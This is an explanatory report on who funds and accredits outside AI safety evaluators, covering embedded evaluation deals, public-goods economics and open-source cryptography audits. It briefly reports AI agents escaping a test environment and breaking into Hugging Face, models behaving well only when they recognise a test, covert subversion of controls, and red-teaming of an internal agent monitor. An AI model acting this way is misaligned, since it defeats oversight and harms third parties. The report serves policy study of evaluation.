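# Funding and accrediting shared bodies that verify AI safety

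## Who checks AI systems today and who pays them

In AI safety verification, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about an AI system's safety against evidence. A developer is a company that trains an AI model. There are only a few leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many other firms build products on their models, so a flaw in one model can appear in all the products that use it. The organisations that check these claims, called verification bodies, are small and mostly young. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Donors, investors and developers each fund some of their work, and a few governments also run testing institutes. A shared verification body provides findings to many users, and no single user bears its costs.

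### The chain from developer to hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The small software vendor that sells the tool rents its language model from a developer and sends each transcript to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one company's program call another's. The vendor and the hospital are both downstream users, meaning they build on, deploy or buy a model that someone else trained.

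Each party sees less than the one before it. The developer has the model, the training data and code, checkpoints (snapshots from earlier in training), and records of what the model did inside the company. It can also run the model with its safeguards off to learn what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The vendor gets the released model with the safeguards on, plus a "system card", the report that usually accompanies a new model and often gives little detail on how the developer reached its results. The vendor can test whether the tool drops a drug dose or invents a symptom, and it can run two developers' models on the same transcripts. The hospital has the finished notes, a contract and whatever the vendor passes on. Unlike the developer and the vendor, it also has its own doctors and patients, and it can compare a sample of notes with recordings.

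So the hospital still has to do some checking of its own, whatever checks were done before the system reached it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that test results are hard to apply to settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results get noisier as testers move from a bare model to the product built around it.

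A hospital cannot answer some other questions however much it spends. One is whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Testers have a better chance of catching this if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave several outside organisations that access for this purpose. Another question is how much harm an attacker could do by retraining a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it retrained the model towards the worst case to see whether it would become dangerous in biology or hacking. The experiment needed infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the major developers and that a hospital's IT department would not have. OpenAI therefore asked outside specialists to review its method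 and results instead of repeating the work, and their comments changed the final procedure.

A verification body's access therefore depends on the developer's consent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can act on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) lists what it received: the final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. This is OpenAI's usual practice. Its published contract excerpts require its written approval before an assessor publishes anything, and they treat the assessor's own work product as confidential. OpenAI's stated reasons, confidentiality and factual accuracy,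 are fair, but they still leave the hospital reading only what the developer has cleared.

Outside evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for evaluators, 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Buyers and governments therefore more or less have to take developers at their word, which is how Kahn (2026) described their position in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

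Proposals to improve how AI systems are checked use four terms that are easy to confuse. In verification, a specialist checks a developer's claim, for example by testing whether a model resists some kind of misuse. Certification is a verification body's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A hospital buying an AI system could ask bidders for such a certificate. Accreditation is a higher body's finding that a verification body is competent and impartial for stated kinds of work, for example biological testing but not cybersecurity. Licensing is a government's permission to act as a verification body under a particular law. Verification can be done well without the other three, and most checking of AI models in 2026 involves none of them.

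### What the verification bodies live on

METR has grown fastest. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026), which cited the group's announcement and tax filing. The figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years while the filing covers one year's contributions. Still, the increase is large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

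None of this money comes from the companies METR examines. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model use. METR has conceded elsewhere that free access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It relies heavily on these relationships, since twelve of the fifteen reports on its list of public evaluations since March 2023 came out of partnerships with a developer. The three that METR did alone all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release weights for anyone to run. A verification body that has no agreement with the developer of a closed model must wait for the release and then test roughly what any customer can.

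The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works out how AI developers should be audited. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. It plans some pilot audits but does not want to become an auditor itself. Kahn reported that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff for two years. The goal equals about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. People with the right skills are scarce, and AI developers also compete to hire them.

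AVERI is fairly open about its donors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists foundations and wealthy individuals, Fathom, several current and former non-executive staff of AI developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check compliance with them. No donor provides a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered API credits. The insurer is the only donor on the list with an obvious commercial use for audits.

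Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks that measure how models perform on tasks from particular industries. Its work comes closest to what the hospital wants to know. According to CNBC, the company grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will want a return, so it will eventually need someone to buy the results.

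Comparable figures are harder to find for Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Both have worked or will work inside OpenAI, whose general policy is to offer all its outside assessors direct payment, API credits or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. Still, the policy makes the developer the default payer for tests before release, and an evaluator that wants to refuse the money needs donors.

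The largest sum involves a consulting firm, Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for evaluating AI models. Evaluators' pay may be only part of that. But if Anthropic spends $1 billion evenly, $200 million a year will go into an arrangement in which the developer pays the evaluator. That is nearly three times what METR's donors pledged in its best six months.

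### Evaluators inside the companies

Accenture's role grew out of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a third researcher to reconstruct what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. METR took no payment for the work.

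On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. Anthropic describes their access as comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which a tester with only API access cannot do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that within a week more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter setting out minimum terms. Under its terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no reward should depend on what it finds. Anthropic's choice of Accenture,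 which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, seems hard to reconcile with the term on other significant business.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR came a month later and looks much more like the pledge. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the redaction. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. That comparison is slightly generous to Anthropic, since a bank cannot choose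 or dismiss its inspector.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier scheme in which METR is the only evaluator on the top tier. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

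OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ considerably among the four. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement at length.

| Body | What it examines | Length | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
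| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement | Not reported | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff |
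| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest whom it would like to speak to, and OpenAI decides. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only once OpenAI has formally confirmed it or Apollo has established it independently. In return, Apollo may describe these limits in public, including any refusal to confirm. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal. They are very useful to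 outside readers because they show the limits of the evidence.

Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four bodies seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. He has a stake in the matter, because OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in October for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. He believes the reason was how he communicated with outside evaluators. Mother Jones, another critic, also has a stake, because its parent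 is suing OpenAI. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a large part of what an embedded evaluator is for.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The first point is true, and Anthropic has written the same. But the lack of standards does not explain why METR has more access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR has six people at Anthropic with something close to an employee's access, while at OpenAI it has one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is narrower than what METR had proposed. The difference reflects what each developer was willing to grant.

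Evaluators with narrow access can still find problems. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether the November terms will let Apollo answer its own questions. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching any definitive finding, though the limits it describes may be the ones set in November.

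Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR covers its own costs for its work at Anthropic. METR's rule against compensation probably also applies to its work at OpenAI. The reports on the agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire neither mention a fee nor rule one out. A fee for Goodfire would not be surprising, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic does not consider paying one's own evaluator a lasting solution and wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

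The hospital does not pay METR or Apollo and has no say in what they examine. Yet it would benefit from almost everything they might find, as would every other buyer of a product built on the same model. It also could not easily tell a careful evaluator from a compliant one. These arrangements leave open who should pay for results that everyone uses and who vouches for the evaluators who produce them.

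## When verification is a public good

Findings that help buyers who never paid for them come close to what economists call a public good. A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep out those who haven't paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses rice as an example of a rivalrous good, since Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has already eaten. A streetlight is non-excludable because Bob cannot stop Sally from walking home by it, even if he paid for it. Whether something is a public good doesn't depend on who supplies it. A charity can provide a public good, and electricity is not one even when a government sells it.

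Paul Samuelson defined non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959. In 1965 James Buchanan wrote about goods that are non-rivalrous but excludable, now known as club goods. A film costs about the same to show to 200 people as to 20, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Club goods are easier to fund than public goods because the supplier can charge for entry.

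Few real goods fit these types exactly. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) opens with Buchanan's remark that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". Samuelson's critics made a similar point to him. Stephen Enke, for example, objected that highways, hospitals and libraries all get worse as more people use them, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*. Samuelson agreed, replying that he had described an extreme case and that most government activity was a blend.

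### What a verification body produces

A verification body produces several things, and they do not all come out the same way on the two tests.

| Product | Does one user's use diminish it? | Can the body keep non-payers out? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | No | No | Public good |
| Test method | No, though individual test questions wear out | Hardly, once the body has described it | Close to a public good |
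| Confidential report | No | Yes, by contract | Club good |
| Certificate | No | Yes, by refusing the use of its mark | Club good |

Any number of evaluators can follow the same test procedure, but the questions in a test lose value once they leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses a question's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal, since a question that every model passes or every model fails cannot separate them. The term z measures the question's exposure, for example through training data or developers tuning their models to the test. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the question cannot tell models apart at all. A set of questions on the open web is therefore a bit like a fish stock, in that anyone can use it but collective use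 can deplete it. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures and protecting the live questions.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of six developers and 51 customer groups. When the evaluator kept its questions private, scores were closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real markets.

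A confidential report is a club good because the verification body can show it to ten insurers and refuse an eleventh. It is harder to limit the report's effects to those who read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites safety issues that the British and American government testing institutes identified before release and that developers then addressed. Everyone who used those models benefited, including people who never saw a report. Paying readers may therefore end up funding a public good, which gives each of them less reason to pay.

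The club for a certificate is the companies that may display it. One company's use of the mark doesn't limit another's, and the body can withhold the mark from any company that doesn't pay or doesn't pass. But buyers can use the mark for free, as when a hospital sees it on a vendor's website and takes it into account.

### An example with 400 users

A buyer of a private good keeps buying until one more unit is worth no more than its price. A public good serves everyone at once, so Samuelson's condition adds up what each person would gain from a little more of it. Society should supply the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

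b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = MC

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 downstream users build on one model. A thorough evaluation of the model costs $2 million, and its published results would be worth $20,000 to each user. No user will spend $2 million alone to gain $20,000. If each commissioned its own evaluation anyway, they would spend $800 million in total and get much the same finding 400 times. One shared evaluation would be worth $8 million to the group, and if the users split its cost equally, each would pay $5,000 and be $15,000 better off.

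But each user does even better if the others pay, because it then keeps the whole $20,000. If too few of the others pay, a user that contributes may lose $5,000 and get nothing. Each user is therefore better off not contributing, except in the unlikely event that its own contribution decides whether the evaluation happens. All 400 users can reason this way, and if they do, nobody runs the evaluation.

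Samuelson's condition also shows how much testing the group should pay for. Suppose that each further week after the basic evaluation costs $200,000. If the first extra week is worth $600 to each of the 400 users, the total benefit is $240,000, so the group should pay for it even though no single user would. If the second is worth only $400 to each user, the total benefit is $160,000 and the group should stop after the first.

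In practice nobody can observe the $20,000. Samuelson saw that people would hide what a public good was worth to them in the hope of free-riding, and a vendor whose bill depends on its answer has an incentive to give a low figure. The Groves-Clarke mechanism is designed to make an honest answer the best one, but it requires very large side payments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

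The verification body could instead sell the results by subscription at $5,000, which turns a public good into a club good. This deals with free riding but excludes vendors who could be served at no extra cost. If another 200 small vendors would each gain $1,000 from the results, they won't subscribe, and $200,000 of benefit is lost.

People free-ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If they all contribute everything, each ends with €20. A student who keeps the €10 while the others contribute everything ends with €28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually come to between 40 and 60 per cent of the best possible total. They fall as the game goes on, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk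 to each other. Students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to how competing software companies behave, but METR's donors show that some people pay for findings that everyone can use. The theory therefore gives reason to expect some verification, but too little.

Esposito and Zhang reach the same conclusion with a formal model, in which a private producer of tests captures only a share α of the value it creates. The producer stops investing when α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost, which is too early because α is below one. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, so the size of α is what matters. For a user in the example who buys the evaluation alone, α is 1/400.

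Sharing does not remove every cost. Suppose each user must also test the model in its own product, as the hospital must check draft notes against recordings, and that this costs $10,000. The 400 users then spend $4 million on their own tests and $2 million on the shared one, so two-thirds of each user's $15,000 bill is for its own test. Sharing the first test cuts its total cost from $800 million to $2 million, but a small vendor may still struggle to pay the remaining $10,000.

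### One strong verifier or several different ones

How badly users undersupply a good depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a 2004 chapter by the economist Hal Varian, compares three cases, using a city's defences as the example. In the total effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many builders thicken one wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the smallest effort, because attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point. In the best shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

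When the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and each party decides alone how much to do, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. That party still does less than would be best for the group. Varian finds the same outcome in the "best shot" case, where the result depends only on the largest single effort.

The shortfall grows with the number of parties. Suppose n identical parties each value a working system at 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. Let P′(x) be the increase in the probability that the system works from one more unit of effort, and suppose it falls as total effort x rises. A party acting alone stops when P′(x) = 1, but the best outcome for the group is to continue until n × P′(x) = 1. With 400 parties, that means continuing until P′(x) = 1/400. In the weakest link case, identical parties have no shortfall. Raising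 the minimum takes more effort from every party, so the group's cost is multiplied by n along with its benefit. If the parties differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system.

Finding a flaw in a model is most like a best-shot problem, since one successful tester is enough. Some searches, such as retraining a model towards the worst case, need deep access and rare skills, and many weak attempts will not replace one good one. For these, Varian's analysis favours funding whichever body can do the work most cheaply. The weakest-link model fits better after the developer has corrected the flaw, because attackers may need only one vendor on a hospital's network that still uses the old version.

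Varian's model does not account for testers who look in different places, which matters a great deal in a search. Say one body finds 70 per cent of serious flaws and a second finds 50 per cent. If the second works just like the first and finds only flaws the first has already found, the two together still find 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, they miss only 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, and find 85 per cent, so the weaker body is worth funding.

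*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values outside evaluators partly for their diversity, since developers' own staff tend to come from a narrow range of backgrounds and places. AI tools could reduce that advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Evaluators who all use the same model for their analysis may therefore miss the same problems, even if their own backgrounds differ.

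Several bodies with different methods seem better than one strong body, provided that each is answerable for its own part of the search. Without that division, having several bodies can backfire. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that when an organisation gives several people a task that any one of them could complete, the result can be less reliable because each relies on the others. The exception is work that needs scarce equipment or unusually deep access, where splitting the money would leave no one able to do it well.

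Varian also considers an attacker, who gives up if the defender has a lower ratio of cost to benefit. In the example, a user defending itself alone has only a four-hundredth of the group's stake but pays as much for each unit of effort as the group would. Users who pool their money could therefore deter attackers that none of them would find worth resisting alone.

### The case for sharing the cost

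The case for shared funding assumes that someone other than the developer must check the model, but the developer could still pay for the check. The developer knows the model best and can usually fix it most cheaply, and Varian's analysis gives some support for making it bear the cost. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, fining the party that can prevent failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses leads to the right amount of effort. Varian adds that this rule, the "least-cost avoider" doctrine, is correct only in rather special circumstances. A fine also works only if a court can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay, and it comes too late to help a hospital choosing a product today.

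*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create outside the company, and that they compete on speed and market position. If testing is left to them, they may not ask for much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25 per cent for third-party replication of evaluations, because the framework promised outside testing only where the developer thought it was warranted. So the objection is right about money, and developers should probably pay a large share. But that is no reason to let them decide whether anyone checks their systems, or who does, since they can pay into a pooled fund.

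The next premise is that buyers will not pay for enough checking on their own. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives two reasons for more optimism. Audits help companies compare suppliers, and a failed certification can damage a supplier's reputation. Government buyers could add to this demand, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists support for procurement decisions among the uses of third-party testing.

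Buyers cannot easily judge what they are paying for. Dave and colleagues describe AI capabilities as a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it. A hospital will notice when a tool writes bad notes, but probably not when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, or when the evaluator never looked for this. Buyers are therefore more likely to pay for comparisons of everyday performance than for searches for rare and serious failures.

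Insurers may not be a better source of demand, even though they pay when things go wrong. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models insurance for services that keep human skills available in case AI fails, and finds that an insurer acting alone won't pay anything for an audit. When strong and weak providers pay the same rate, the strong ones overpay and the insurer keeps the difference, so an audit that told them apart would reduce its margin. The model concerns human backup skills, so it applies only loosely to AI safety. The paper's remedy is also fairly modest. It proposes a documentation standard that would let whoever values the audit buy it from the insurer, which would improve the market without public funding.

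The case for shared funding also depends on one check of the model being useful to many users, and critics reply that most of the risk lies in the particular use. They have a point, and the example includes the $10,000 test for that reason. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for testing both before deployment, so that someone has examined a system before it affects people, and afterward, to capture the risks that arise in practice. Even if most of the risk is local, the shared test can be worth its price. In the example it breaks even when its results are worth $5,000 to each user, so the critics would have to show that the original estimate of $20,000 was four times too high. Some local evidence is also worth sharing, because a report of harm from one hospital can warn every other hospital that uses the same tool.

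The remaining premise is that those who benefit should pay, but the group of 400 users doesn't include everyone who benefits. Much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who are not customers, such as the potential victims of an attack that a less safe model would have made easier. Catalini and colleagues see this as the central market failure, because companies that deploy unverified AI keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. They want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

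The sum in Samuelson's condition includes everyone who benefits, whether or not they are customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a more thorough evaluation costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to users and $5 million to outsiders. Society should pay for it, because the total benefit of $13 million exceeds the cost. But a club of users would turn it down, even if the club had solved free riding among its members, because it is worth only $8 million to them. Outsiders are too scattered to form a club, so the missing $2 million would have to come from taxpayers, donors or a charge on developers.

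Other industries with similar risks rely heavily on public bodies for auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found more government involvement where third parties could suffer serious harm, where risks were uncertain, and where checks were costly or involved sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge it, while private auditors do most of the checking of radio devices. The comparison doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so it can't prove that public involvement improves safety. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend funding from both public budgets and industry fees. In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) supported part of this approach. Its *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*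 (2024) favoured more federal support for independent auditing. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems in case private auditors fell short.

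## How open-source cryptography gets reviewed and funded

Cryptographers have faced the same funding problem for much longer than AI evaluators. Cryptographic software keeps data secret and lets a computer check the identity of whoever is at the other end of a connection. Much of it is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code without paying. Banks, hospitals and phone makers often rely on the same few libraries, so a careful review of one helps everyone who uses it.

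Reviews of open-source cryptography have been funded in four ways. Companies have given money after a failure, intermediaries have arranged audits by specialist firms, a government agency has run public competitions, and vendors have paid accredited laboratories.

### Money after a failure

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw, called Heartbleed, that had been in its public code for more than two years. A visitor's computer could check that a connection was still open by sending the server a short message and its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

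In a post quoted in *economics of free software* (2014), Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote that its foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, but its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. ACM Queue calculated that the donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time each year, for more than half a million lines of code. It also described the foundation as little more than a consultancy for US government cryptography tests. So companies did pay OpenSSL, but mostly for work they needed themselves. According to Portside, Marquess said that OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

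The Heartbleed bug drew users' attention to OpenSSL. About 200 people donated in the first week or so, and ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* put the total at $9,000. Marquess wanted half a dozen full-time employees and had one. Larger sums came only when companies acted together. LXer reported that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon were among those that agreed to give $300,000 each over three years. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that technology companies fund, managed this money through a new body, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code, and also supported other neglected projects.

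The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, took over the initiative's work in 2020. In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell in a widely used logging library caused another emergency. Two months later, Google and Microsoft gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, a fund associated with OpenSSF. Alpha-Omega's *Reports* list Node.js, the Eclipse Foundation, the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation among its first recipients. Amazon Web Services (AWS) later joined as a funder. The grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and safer release tools. According to AWS, the sponsors choose projects together with maintainers, the people who look after a project's code.

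By March 2026 Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The average grant was somewhat under $300,000, enough to employ a security engineer for a year or two. Pooled funding has outlasted the outrage over Heartbleed, which counts in its favour. But it depends on a few large companies that can stop giving at any time, and both of its periods of rapid growth followed an emergency.

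### Brokered audits

In 2013 many people encrypted their hard disks with TrueCrypt, a free program whose developers were anonymous. Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance had made its users worry that it might contain backdoors. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Kenneth White, a security researcher, founded the Open Crypto Audit Project and raised about $70,000 from the public to pay for a review. The organisers picked the auditors and published the two resulting reports in full.

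The security firm iSEC Partners examined TrueCrypt's Windows driver and the code that starts an encrypted computer. In April 2014 it reported eleven weaknesses, none of high severity, and no sign of a backdoor. TrueCrypt's developers abandoned the program a few weeks later, with a vague warning that it might contain unfixed flaws. The audit project still went ahead with a review of the encryption itself. In April 2015 a team from NCC Group, which owned iSEC, reported four weaknesses, two of them serious, and again no backdoor.

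Five months later James Forshaw of Google found two more flaws in the Windows driver, which iSEC had reviewed. One of them let an ordinary program take full control of the computer. Any audit with a fixed budget leaves some code less closely read, so this doesn't show that iSEC was careless. The public had paid for an answer about backdoors, and the two reports answered that question fairly well, but they were much weaker evidence that no other serious flaws remained.

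The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), founded in 2015, made this routine. A sponsor pays OSTIF, which agrees on the scope of an audit with the project's maintainers, selects an auditing firm, tracks the fixes and publishes the result. One of its first audits covered VeraCrypt, TrueCrypt's successor. More recently, the French firm Quarkslab reviewed Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin, with funding from Brink and Chaincode Labs.

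OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a budget of $2.8 million for the year, from ten funding bodies. Auditing and administration took 87 per cent and overhead 13 per cent. Eight firms carried out the work, and OSTIF published 24 audits at an average of roughly $100,000 each. The average is inexact because some of the money went on audits still under way.

The auditors reported 231 findings, of which 16 were critical or high in severity and 34 were medium. OSTIF's website states that maintainers fixed over 98 per cent of the findings. Its annual report states that they fixed every finding of medium severity or above and 80 per cent of the other 181, which works out to about 84 per cent overall. OSTIF may have counted at different dates. A buyer can read the audit reports to check what the auditors looked at.

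Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does the same with public money. It invests in open-source software that much of the economy depends on, and it hires OSTIF to arrange some of its audits. OSTIF (2026) reports that $642,000 from the agency paid for nine audits in 2024 and 2025, which produced 66 findings, six of them critical or high severity. An audit of conda-forge, which distributes software packages, found one critical and two high-severity flaws, while an audit of part of curl, a data transfer tool, produced only two informational notes. The curl audit also produced better fuzz tests, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it fails. Maintainers can keep running these tests after the audit ends.

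An intermediary removes one source of pressure on the auditor. Quarkslab's next job depends more on OSTIF's opinion of its work than on whether Bitcoin Core's maintainers liked the report. But the sponsor still chooses which project gets an audit, and a project that no sponsor chooses gets none. OSTIF also needs its ten funders to fund it again next year.

### Open competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has often had cryptographers review designs without paying them. It chose the AES cipher in 2000 from 15 candidates, and in 2012 it chose the SHA-3 hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of a file, from 64 submissions. In December 2016 it began its largest competition, to replace the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic, because a big enough quantum computer would break it. NIST received 82 submissions by the deadline a year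 later and accepted 69 as complete.

Each team had to publish its full design, working code and its own analysis of possible attacks. NIST required that breaking a design at the lowest security level be at least as hard as finding a key for the AES-128 cipher by trial and error. Teams then attacked each other's designs. In 2019 a group led by Jintai Ding, one of the designers of a signature scheme called Rainbow, published an attack on a rival scheme called LUOV. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, published an attack on Rainbow, which was by then one of three finalists for digital signatures. His attack recovered a secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

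On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE, a scheme for exchanging secret keys, into a fourth round for further study. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack drew on a theorem from 1997, and the design behind SIKE dated from 2011, so specialists had had more than ten years to find the attack.

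NIST paid its own staff to run the process, and universities, companies and research funders paid everyone else. Nobody chose the reviewers, and they published almost everything they found. In August 2024 NIST issued three standards, based on the schemes Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, and in March 2025 it selected HQC as a backup. The process kept two broken designs from becoming standards at very little cost to taxpayers, but the first standards took nearly eight years.

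### Accredited laboratories

A competition settles which mathematical design to use, but a product can still implement a good design badly. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency have run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program since 1995 to address that risk. A module is the part of a product that does the cryptography. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data may only use modules the programme has validated.

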